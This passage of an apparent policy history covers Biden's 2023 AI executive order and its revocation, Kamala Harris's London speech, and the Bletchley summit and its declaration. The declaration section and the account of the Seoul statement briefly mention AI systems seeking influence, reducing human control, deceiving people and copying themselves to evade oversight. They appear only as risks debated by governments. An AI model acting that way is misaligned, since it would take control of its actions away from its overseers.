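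Critics of the order complained mainly about policing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law welcomed the order but said it did not do enough about harmful police uses of AI, such as discriminatory facial recognition. Fight for the Future (2023), a digital-rights group, thought it "unclear" whether the order would make anyone safer, particularly from law enforcement. Both groups had signed the September letter.

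Industry groups were divided over the order. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a technology trade association, called it an "AI red tape wish list". But Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023) reported that some of NetChoice's members, including Meta, Google and Amazon, also belonged to industry groups that had welcomed the order.

### Where the provisions came from

The civil-rights provisions would probably have existed in some form without the letters. The AI Bill of Rights appeared eight months before the first letter, and in February 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14091 on racial equity, which told agencies to use their powers against algorithmic discrimination. In October, he named both documents as steps to build on. Two laws passed before 2023 dealt with guidance on federal use of AI, and OMB had promised in May to publish a draft of such guidance. Axios also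 credited an earlier bill, Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, with laying the groundwork for the civil-rights language.

The council is more likely to reflect outside influence. Axios' *Progressives press Biden to issue an AI executive order* (2023) reported that the Center for American Progress asked for one in April. The Center repeated the request with its partners in August, and Biden created one. But presidents often set up a council when several departments share a problem, so his staff could have thought of it themselves. The campaign may also have influenced section 10's explicit reference to the AI Bill of Rights, since the order could have taken a list of practices from NIST's framework alone.

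Boak and O'Brien wrote that the White House faced "significant pressure from Democratic allies, including labor and civil rights groups". Biden met advocates in a San Francisco hotel in June and told them to take as long as they needed. This suggests that the groups mattered, but it doesn't connect them to any specific sentence in the order. The US Chamber of Commerce was pressing in the opposite direction. The order used the AI Bill of Rights as a source without making it law, which was a compromise between the two sides, intended or not.

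The president's staff emphasised his own interest. Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, recalled Biden telling him that "we can't move at a normal government pace". Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media. In the final week, a meeting to review the order was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70. Bruce Reed, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* with him at Camp David, said that the film, whose villain is a rogue AI, gave the president "plenty more to worry about". But Reed told reporters this story on the day of the signing, when the White House wanted to show how engaged Biden was.

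Barack Obama also helped draft the order. An aide told ABC News that Obama had spoken to company leaders, academics, and civil-society advocates who were concerned about AI, according to Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*. He therefore gave both sides another way to reach the president.

The most specific claim about outside drafting concerns section 4, on safety and security. Ted Cruz, an opponent of the order and the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the claim in a September 2024 letter to RAND, a large policy research organisation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He said that RAND's president had admitted helping the White House with the order and, citing press reports, alleged that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts. He also said that the final text included all six recommendations a RAND official had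 made to Congress in September 2023.

Cruz also pointed out that RAND's president helped oversee Anthropic as a trustee, and that RAND had received $16 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on the risks of advanced AI. He made a partisan case, describing the order as a plan to control speech and calling NIST's safety standards "woke". He acknowledged that a RAND spokesperson had described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

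Even on RAND's more modest account, its researchers were more closely involved with the text of section 4 than the letter-writers are known to have been with section 7. This is evidence that specialists in security risks had access. It is weaker evidence that the extinction framing influenced the order, since an expert can recommend reporting rules because of biological weapons and cyberattacks alone. Biden also built on the voluntary commitments that companies had made in July.

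### The guidance on federal use, from draft to final

OMB published its draft guidance on 1 November, alongside Harris's speech in London. It listed uses of AI that agencies should presume would affect people's rights. Before adopting a system for one of these uses, an agency would have to assess its likely effects and test it in realistic conditions. Afterwards it would have to monitor the system and offer people a remedy. Each agency would have a chief AI officer, who could waive the requirements.

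The Leadership Conference (2023), the Center for American Progress, the Center for Democracy & Technology and many others responded on 5 December that the draft "puts the rights-protecting principles of the AI Bill of Rights into practice". They may have lowered their September standard once they saw what was achievable, but the draft was also stronger than a mere reference to the principles would have been.

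They still worried about loopholes. They wanted waivers to expire, agencies to publish them, and officials to reconsider them if a system was doing harm. They asked OMB to make clear that the rules covered federal grants to states and cities. They also warned that the draft's rules on notice and remedies fell below the constitutional minimum for decisions about public benefits, most of which are made by state and local officials.

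The final memorandum, M-24-10, came out on 28 March 2024. Agencies had to follow the minimum practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using any system that didn't comply, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. They also had to review waivers every year and publish a summary of each one with the reasons for it, both of which the groups had requested in December 2023. This is better evidence of the groups' influence than anything in the order itself, because their requests were narrow and responded to a specific draft, though other people may have asked for the same changes.

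By the order's first anniversary, the White House had reported more than 100 completed actions. In Bagchi's *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews Call for Action*, the Leadership Conference welcomed the work on bias and promised to check whether it was strong enough. President Trump revoked the order less than three months later, in January 2025.

### Revocation and replacement

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that hindered America's "global AI dominance". He gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memorandum on buying AI.

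The equity and safety-testing halves of Biden's order both lost their legal basis, but Trump's stated reasons were aimed more at the equity half. He wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which has little to do with testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

OMB replaced the two memoranda in April 2025, but kept more of them than this language suggested. Agencies still had to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, keep people in charge and offer appeals. They had a year to comply. OMB did drop the separate duty to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it, which was the protection civil-rights groups cared about most.

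Trump then moved further from their position. In July 2025 he issued an action plan and an order on what he called "woke AI" in federal purchasing. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference (2025) replied that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works for people. On 11 December he signed an order against state AI laws. Civil-rights leaders complained that it singled out laws on algorithmic discrimination.

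In a joint statement published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Maya Wiley objected to blocking local protections "while there are no federal safeguards to speak of". Her description of federal safeguards was too sweeping, because OMB's rules still covered agencies' own systems and the old civil-rights laws still applied to employers and landlords. But the federal government had stopped trying to extend those protections and was challenging states that did.

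The security half of the 2023 order partly returned on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order under which developers of frontier models can give the government access before release. He had postponed the signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The National Security Agency runs classified tests under the new order, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already submitted models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* noted, so the order made an existing practice more formal.

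Biden required companies to report, but Trump's scheme is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out using it to create a licensing system (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It is also narrower, intended mainly to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. It therefore returned more because of cybersecurity than because of fear of extinction. Concern about hackers could survive a change of president, but concern about algorithmic discrimination did not.

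## Kamala Harris's speech in London

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI at the American embassy in London, 50 miles away. *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) records her asking other governments to define AI safety as covering "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Civil-rights groups and unions had been asking for a similar emphasis since the spring.

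Harris spoke for 15 minutes. There were about 250 guests from companies, universities, civil society and other governments, according to the press pool reporter (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). The former prime minister Theresa May was among them.

### Bioweapons and a health plan

Harris began by conceding that AI could enable cyberattacks on a scale nobody had seen before and help design biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often called these "existential threats" because they could endanger humanity's existence, and that they were "without question" profound and demanded global action.

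She then said that other threats were already causing harm and "to many people, also feel existential". She gave four cases:

- A faulty algorithm removes an older man from his health plan.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison.
- A flood of AI-enabled disinformation leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction.

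Harris argued that harms short of human extinction could also be existential. She gave the examples of an elderly man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father who is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, which she called existential for his family. She said AI-enabled disinformation was existential for democracy when it left people unable to tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI would be truly safe only if governments managed all these dangers.

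Both catastrophes she named require someone who wants to do harm. She did not mention loss of control over AI systems, which was one of the two dangers on Sunak's agenda, and the executive order Biden signed two days before her speech included the phrase "the evasion of human control". When Harris arrived at Bletchley the day after the speech, a reporter asked whether AI would "exterminate us", and she did not answer (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*).

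Harris also conceded less than it seems. An attack that killed millions would be a catastrophe but not extinction, and she did not explain how one could lead to the other. Someone who thought extinction practically impossible could still agree with her about the weapons.

Even so, Harris conceded more than some critics would have. In Scientific American in August 2023, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna had also cited wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, but they called AI's potential to wipe out humanity "imagined". Harris raised the objection about priorities without claiming that the extinction argument was wrong or a distraction.

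### Two meanings of "existential"

In the debate over AI, an existential threat usually means one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Harris used the word in a second sense, for a threat that could ruin a person's life. According to a White House background note that Bilbassy-Charters circulated before the speech, Harris had often asked "existential to whom?"

The word "existential" fits some of Harris's examples better than others. A man who loses his health insurance may die for lack of treatment, and a democracy can cease to exist. Wrongful imprisonment and threats from an abusive partner can be devastating, but calling them "existential" is closer to metaphor.

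Harris's broader definition of "AI safety" had a practical purpose. In 2023 governments were creating institutes, budgets and summits for AI safety, so the definition would affect what officials worked on. If safety meant only preventing catastrophe, that work would not cover cases such as someone being wrongly jailed because of software.

The objection is that this blurs a difference that matters for policy. A court can free the father and compensate him, and an insurer can restore the health plan, but nobody can undo an extinction. If every grave harm is existential, governments can no longer use the word to decide what to do first, and Harris offered no other way to decide. The Future of Life Institute had not offered one either in its reply to critics of the pause letter.

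However, Harris's definition of safety does not depend on the word "existential", and she could have reached the same conclusion without her four rhetorical questions. A system that sends innocent people to prison is unsafe for them whether or not anyone calls the danger existential.

The Spectator's hostile review, *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), argued that people wrongly lost health cover or were wrongly imprisoned long before AI, and that "not everything is about civil rights". The first point has some merit, because Harris gave no evidence of how often AI caused such mistakes. But AI can spread old harms in new ways. One faulty algorithm can repeat its error for every member of a health plan, and an abuser with deepfake software can use a fake photograph instead of a real one.

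Transformer's *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written when she was about to run for president in 2024, cited the same speech as a sign that she took existential risk seriously. The speech can be read that way, but she spent only a few sentences on catastrophe and most of the rest on rights, government policy and company conduct.

### What she announced

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) listed four main initiatives. The first was a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the standards agency. It would test models for dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarking and algorithmic discrimination. Its remit therefore matched Harris's broad definition of safety.

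The second measure, draft guidance on the government's own use of AI, was the closest to what civil-rights groups had requested. Harris also presented the final version in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that its safeguards would apply to uses from facial recognition at airports to tools that help determine mortgages.

Harris announced that 30 countries had joined an American declaration on military AI, first issued in February. They included Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. The declaration, a political commitment, set out norms such as legal review, rigorous testing and compliance with the laws of war. Harris called on more countries to join.

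In the last initiative, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Open Society and Mozilla, promised more than $200 million. They organised their plans under five headings: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules. Catastrophic risk is not among them, though work on international rules could include it.

Harris was tougher on companies than Sunak had been the week before. She called their voluntary commitments an "initial step" and asked Congress to legislate. Without strong oversight, she said, some technology companies "choose to prioritize profit" over their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies.

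### Where the message came from

Harris had been combining the two kinds of risk since her statement of 4 May, more than a month before the civil-rights groups' first letter. In that statement, 10News' *Experts* reported, she also warned that AI could "erode public trust and faith in democracy", a concern similar to her fourth case in London.

Harris's four cases in London included none of the examples credited to the ten consumer, labour and civil-rights leaders she met on 12 July, so that meeting seems a less likely source for the speech than it first appears. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) credits the visitors with three examples: scams aimed at older people, a biased hiring algorithm and trackers in warehouses.

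The examples may not have been new to the White House either. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023) reproduces a background note that officials supplied before Harris began her remarks. The note contained all three examples and her planned rejection of the "false choice" between innovation and protecting people. Part of it refers to "tomorrow's meeting", so officials had evidently drafted it the day before. Harris therefore did not pick up the phrase "false choice" from Alexandra Reeve Givens, who used it at the meeting. The groups could still have supplied the examples while officials were preparing.

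Two of the cases Harris raised in London relate to her earlier work. As attorney general of California, she led prosecutions for online harassment, including harassment of women. As a senator, she took part in the Intelligence Committee's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. She brought up that investigation the day after the speech, when a reporter asked about disinformation (*Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle*, Harris, 2023).

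Harris's example of the young father resembles the letters more closely. The groups had addressed most of their letters to her, alone or with Biden, and the ACLU's had cited wrongful arrests after false facial-recognition matches. That makes the letters a plausible source, but such arrests were well known by then, so her staff could have learned of them from a newspaper.

The letter that most resembles the speech arrived too late to have inspired it. On 31 October, Markey and Jacobs (2023) and 21 other members of Congress asked Harris to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit. But her office had been briefing reporters, and by early that afternoon Stickings had reported the "full spectrum" message in *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*. Five days earlier, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023) had said that Harris would use the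 trip to argue for civil rights, labour rights and a role for civil society.

For its phrase about an inclusive definition, the lawmakers' letter cites "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a July article in *Science* by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. The article may also have been a source for Harris's speech. Its title is nearly the same question as her "existential to whom?", and Nelson had led the White House science office. These links do not establish that Harris or her speechwriters used the article.

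Officials credited Harris with pressing colleagues to finish the executive order in time, saying she disliked arriving on trips "empty handed", according to a Politico report reproduced in Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024). One official said this happened in June, after the White House had announced the order, but the announcement came on 21 July. The account may be broadly right, but it also helped make Harris look influential. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposed the extinction framing, thought she had been active in making AI policy but found it hard to tell which policies were hers (R Street Institute's *Biden looks to preserve tech, cyber legacy with veto threat*).

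### The argument over timing

*US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum"* (Reuters, 2023) reported that some British executives and lawmakers suspected Washington wanted to overshadow Sunak. Two sources told Reuters that Harris had invited research groups to a closed meeting at the embassy that day, which might have forced some guests to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of a London AI company, said this "undermines the core focus" of the summit.

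It is unclear how many people left, or exactly what they attended. The pool reports mention only a closed event with embassy staff after the speech, and Harris was back at her hotel by 15:24. Reporters may not have known about another meeting.

British officials were gracious in public. A source in the technology department told Reuters that a "policy blitz" during the summit was not necessarily bad, but said, "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." A Downing Street source told The Independent that it was "all part of it" (*Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum'*). Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, denied that the Americans were upstaging Britain and said the two countries were working "hand in glove" (Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023)). Sunak told Harris that evening that her speech had been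 "incredibly significant".

Politico called Harris's speech a "gentle rebuke" to a summit preoccupied with unrealised risks. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, replied to her criticism that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones. That is a reasonable defence of the summit's urgency, but it does not address Harris's point about discrimination, which concerned systems already in use.

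### Rivalry and conviction

The White House's background note said that Harris would "re-assert US global leadership on AI", and aides told Politico she wanted other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States had "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive". Bloomberg reported that Harris spoke away from Bletchley to get more press attention, and that her team was pleased with the result.

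The new American institute is weaker evidence than it first appeared that the US meant to surprise and upstage Sunak. He had promised the "world's first" AI safety institute only the week before, but a British official told Bloomberg that the Americans had disclosed their own plan months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also announced the institute at Bletchley. GZERO Media (2023) thought that Biden had drawn some attention away from Sunak with the executive order, which gave people more to study.

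Rivalry with Sunak explains where and when Harris spoke better than it explains what she said. She could have upstaged him with a speech about bioweapons and the order's new reporting rules. Instead she repeated themes from May and July, when she was speaking mainly to Americans, so she probably did not invent the message to embarrass him. This does not prove that she believed it, since the message also pleased unions and civil-rights groups that mattered to Democrats. A coalition of labour, competition and technology-safety advocates later wrote to thank her for highlighting present harms.

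Her office's work on the guest list is better evidence that she meant it. The office helped ensure that civil-society leaders were invited to Bletchley, according to a person familiar with the effort quoted by ITPro Today. Givens, Nelson and Deborah Raji were among those expected to attend. The effort brought little publicity, but the account comes from one anonymous source, who may have wanted to flatter her. Harris told reporters on 2 November that giving civil society "an equal voice at the table" had been a priority. The published list of attendees still included no trade unions.

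## The Bletchley summit and its declaration

Before Harris spoke in London, British officials had already set aside part of the Bletchley Park summit for the harms she described. The declaration that governments issued that day lists rights, fairness and bias before it mentions catastrophe, but almost all the new work it sets out concerns the most powerful models.

### How bias joined the programme

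The scope document of 25 September had limited the summit to misuse and loss of control. On 16 October the UK government published a programme with four discussions of risk. Three covered those two risks and unpredictable leaps in what models could do. The fourth covered the risks of bringing frontier AI into society, including election disruption, bias, crime and global inequality.

Critics complained throughout the intervening weeks. CAIDP's *UK AI Summit*, a dated list of documents and press reports, includes two articles from 29 September about the summit's narrow scope and a Bloomberg story from 15 October about plans to discuss election disruption. In PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the original proposal had been "very much about existential risk and biosecurity". He said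 it had widened as the government received feedback over the summer.

Birtwhistle was watching from outside the government, but the dates fit his account. The official consultation is a less likely cause, because only two of its four main events took place before the programme came out. Ministers also had their own reason to worry about disinformation, since Britain had to hold a general election by January 2025.

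The fourth discussion was still limited to frontier AI, which excluded most of the older software that civil-rights groups complained about, such as programs that score tenants or match faces. But officials chose a critic to chair it, Marietje Schaake, who signed the civil-society statement as a summit attendee.

A week later, Sunak's representative, Matt Clifford, went further than the scope document. Greg Clark, who chaired a committee of MPs, asked him whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He added that AI had worsened many of these social risks but had not created them. His view of what "safety" covered was now close to Harris's.

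### The declaration, paragraph by paragraph

On 1 November the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to. Its first two paragraphs are mostly about AI's benefits, though they also mention human rights and AI's existing use in housing, employment, education, health and justice.

In the third paragraph, the governments accepted that AI poses "significant risks" in those parts of daily life. The issues they said needed attention included human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy. They called all these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them".

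Civil-rights campaigners would have recognised most of the problems on that list, although the declaration does not use the words "discrimination", "surveillance" or "workers". The governments welcomed work on these problems in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives", where British officials had wanted to leave them in September. The declaration named no forum, assigned no tasks and set no deadline.

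In the fourth paragraph, on frontier AI, the governments wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called the need to understand these risks "especially urgent", which was slightly stronger wording than they used for rights.

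The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. It uses "catastrophic", a much broader word that a government could apply to a cyberattack on hospitals without believing that AI might end humanity.

In the remaining paragraphs of the declaration, the governments said they would cooperate on the "broad range of risks" through existing forums, but would "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier AI, including at future summits. Their agenda was explicitly about frontier risk. They would build a shared scientific understanding of it, and each country would develop policies, including safety tests, research and more openness from developers. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier safety.

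The Bletchley Declaration did not bind any company. The governments wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit harmful capabilities.

Connected by Data, which helped organise the unions' letter to Sunak, noted that the governments had begun with existing uses and harms before focusing on frontier AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed the attention to both. Although he worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he warned that attention to frontier AI "must not detract" from dealing with systems already affecting vulnerable communities.

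### What changed after 16 October

Bloomberg obtained a draft of the declaration dated 16 October. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted parts of it three days later in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable of "catastrophic harm"*. The final text differs from those excerpts in several small ways and one large one.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
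| Loss of control | Systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" that "may arise" |
| Scale of harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of that harm | Models' "most dangerous capabilities" | Models' "most significant capabilities" |
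| Frontier capabilities | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
| Tests | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |
| How to design and use AI | It "must be" safe and human-centric | It "should be" safe and human-centric |

The large change is in the first row. The idea of a system that seeks influence at people's expense is close to the centre of the argument for extinction risk, and it was the step critics had attacked hardest. The final wording refers instead to a gap between what people intend and what a system does. That gap could lead to a system that seeks power, but also to something more ordinary, such as a program that exploits a badly written goal. The governments kept the concept of alignment, which comes from the researchers who feared a catastrophe, but dropped those researchers' most disputed prediction.

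The word "dangerous" appears four times in the published excerpts but not in the final text. The final text kept "catastrophic", the word Milligan and Deutsch reported Sunak was pushing for.

The excerpts do not contain the word "extinction" either, so there is no sign that anyone removed it. Sunak may never have asked other governments to accept it. He still made the comparison himself on 2 November, the day after the declaration came out, when he told reporters there was a case for believing that AI "may pose risks on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war", according to Bloomberg.

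The excerpts don't show where the paragraph on rights came from. They contain nothing about bias, fairness or privacy, but Milligan and Deutsch were writing a story about catastrophic harm and had little reason to quote a list of familiar principles. The paragraph could have been in the draft from the start, or negotiators could have added, lengthened or shortened it later. Without the full draft, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the objectors got it included. The same is true of the clause about disinformation.

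Officials hoped to settle the declaration's wording by 25 October. It is not publicly known whether they met that target. If they did, the unions' letter, Mozilla's statement and the letter from Markey and Jacobs to Harris all came too late to affect it.

### Who could have wanted the changes

Clifford would not tell MPs what each country had asked for, but said that open-source models and how broadly to define "safety" were among the questions that remained unsettled. He added that the argument over open source had come up in negotiations on the text. The final declaration does not mention open models, as one would expect if the governments could not agree about them.

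The United States had a motive to broaden the declaration. ITPro Today reported that the summit had shown that London and Washington had different priorities, and Harris publicly defended much of the declaration's third paragraph. The Americans are less likely to have objected to the passage on systems that seek influence, since Biden's order of the same week described a similar danger.

According to Milligan and Deutsch, the European Commission wanted the summit's approach to fit EU law, including its attention to advanced systems that might "lose control". The EU's interests are easier to see in the declaration's fifth paragraph, where the governments allowed for classifying risks according to each country's legal framework. The same paragraph recommends a "pro-innovation" approach, a phrase from the title of Britain's white paper, and mentions codes of conduct, which the Group of Seven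 was then preparing. The paragraph seems to list positions that governments had brought to the summit.

An EU official told reporters before the summit that AI was already "a bit of a crowded space" for international meetings. The declaration mentions existing forums five times, which would have suited the EU. It also suited Britain, which had promised not to duplicate other work.

Clifford's account suggests that China was less likely to resist alarming language than might be expected. In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, he recalled that people he met in Beijing used a list of risks "extremely similar" to the one found on Western safety forums. People at one research institute there talked to him about AI systems that copy themselves. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, noted that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a call for stricter measures against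 existential risk, though this was not official policy.

China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, defended the open release of models and said that all nations had the right to develop AI. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes an analyst who took the second remark as a reference to American limits on chip exports. The declaration does not mention either subject. Clifford told MPs that it had to stay "relatively high-level", and he told ChinaTalk that Britain had always expected the global part of the agreement to be "thin".

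Poorer countries probably had more influence on the sixth paragraph, where the governments supported helping developing countries build their own AI skills and resources. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists nine participants outside the main existing groups on AI, including Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia. Neither the extinction warnings nor the American civil-rights letters had included a request for such help. However, Britain may have offered it unprompted, since it also announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI work in Africa.

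Civil-society groups had their best chance to influence the declaration in September and early October, when they were criticising the summit's scope and officials were still drafting. They may have made it harder for Britain to publish a text about frontier AI alone. But fairness, transparency and accountability had been standard subjects of international AI agreements since at least 2019, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its principles. Officials could therefore have drafted the declaration's third paragraph from existing documents.

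Ordinary bargaining explains the changes in the table at least as well as any single objector does. Meyer called the declaration a compromise between "frenemies and outright rivals". A government that disliked talk of extinction would have had a reason to replace "dangerous" with "harmful", but no particular reason to turn "must" into "should" or "clear" metrics into "appropriate" ones. Negotiators make changes like the last two when 29 parties have to accept every sentence. The passage about systems seeking influence was the most specific and the most speculative in the excerpts, so bargaining was likely to weaken or remove it even if nobody had campaigned against it.

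### What people said in the rooms

Participants were blunter in the closed discussions on 1 November. Officials wrote summaries with the chairs and published them as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The word "existential", which is not in the declaration, appears in two of the eight summaries, with a different meaning in each.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the session on loss of control. Her group concluded that current models posed no existential risk and were easy to control because they needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. The group thought it unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human oversight, but saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models.

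Teo's group then suggested that governments might need to impose restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". A pause had been the central demand of the pause letter seven months earlier. It now appeared in an official document as something to consider, but no government took it up in the declaration.

The group in Schaake's session said that current models posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Harris made a similar argument in London that day. Schaake's group wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property applied to AI, to test models in the settings where people use them, and to put citizens on advisory boards.

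Other sessions mixed the two sets of concerns. The scientists asked for off-switches that nobody could remove and wanted companies to carry the burden of proving safety, as Bengio would ask the US Senate to require a month later. They also warned about the concentration of power, called for more public involvement, and wanted to discuss open and closed models "but not too heatedly". A group chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences worried that nobody could withdraw an open model after its release, whereas China's vice minister had defended openness.

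The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) recorded "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". Participants recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but also wanted governments to tackle current harms just as urgently. CSIS considered this the greatest point of contention at the summit. These summaries are good evidence that the objections were raised at the summit, but weaker evidence of who agreed with them, because they name only the chairs and Britain published them without asking other countries to endorse them.

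In Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*, one minister, Alexandra van Huffelen of the Netherlands, said on the record that she would like more trade unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits. The unions had asked for much the same two days earlier.

The summit's most concrete results concerned frontier AI. All the countries backed a "State of the Science" report, which Britain asked Bengio to lead. British officials had circulated a plan for the report in October, before the summit. Clifford told MPs that it drew on the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises research for governments.

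On 2 November a smaller group agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral, but not China. Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement, explaining that Chinese and Western companies served separate markets and that such intrusive testing required close security ties. He said the tests were for "the most extreme risks". The discussion of society and bias produced no similar plan.

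### Later summits, the scientific report and the British institute

The framing changed again at Seoul in May 2024, when the leaders of ten countries and the EU treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety in the Seoul Declaration. A separate statement by ministers was more explicit than the Bletchley text about loss of control, an idea that negotiators had softened in 2023. It described severe risks from systems able to evade human oversight, including by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

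China attended in Seoul but did not join that statement. This fits the theory that China had been the obstacle to stronger wording at Bletchley, but does not prove it. Governments had also had six more months to study the problem, and a different group of countries was negotiating a different text.

The organisers of the February 2025 summit in Paris replaced "safety" with "action" in its name. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered work, the environment and access to the technology. It offered much less to people who feared a catastrophe. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Britain complained that the statement did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not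 its safety. The American government now rejected Harris's message as well as Sunak's. India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit.

The scientific report treated safety more broadly than the declaration's work programme. Bengio's group published an interim version for the Seoul summit and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. The full report covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, so it discusses bias, privacy and job losses alongside biological weapons and loss of control. The experts reported wide disagreement about how likely loss of control was. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities.

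On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the Labour government, which had replaced Sunak's, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been an official part of the institute's remit for about 15 months. The institute would prioritise serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It continued to study loss of control.

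## Did extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms?

Britain's decision to drop bias from its AI institute's work is poor evidence that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms. Critics of the warnings had predicted roughly this outcome, but the institute's new priority was security in general, not extinction.

The claim is hard to test partly because "attention" could mean that of the public, the press or governments. Maya Wiley complained about headlines, and Andrew Ng about politicians' limited time. A warning might divert civil servants from dealing with biased software even if voters stayed as worried about it as before.

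Swoboda and colleagues point out that the claim also requires talk of extinction to produce something, such as hype or greater prominence for technology executives, that then crowds out work on present harms. They accept that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could have this effect, but they doubt that talk of extinction made the executives prominent.

### The public

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT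 had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

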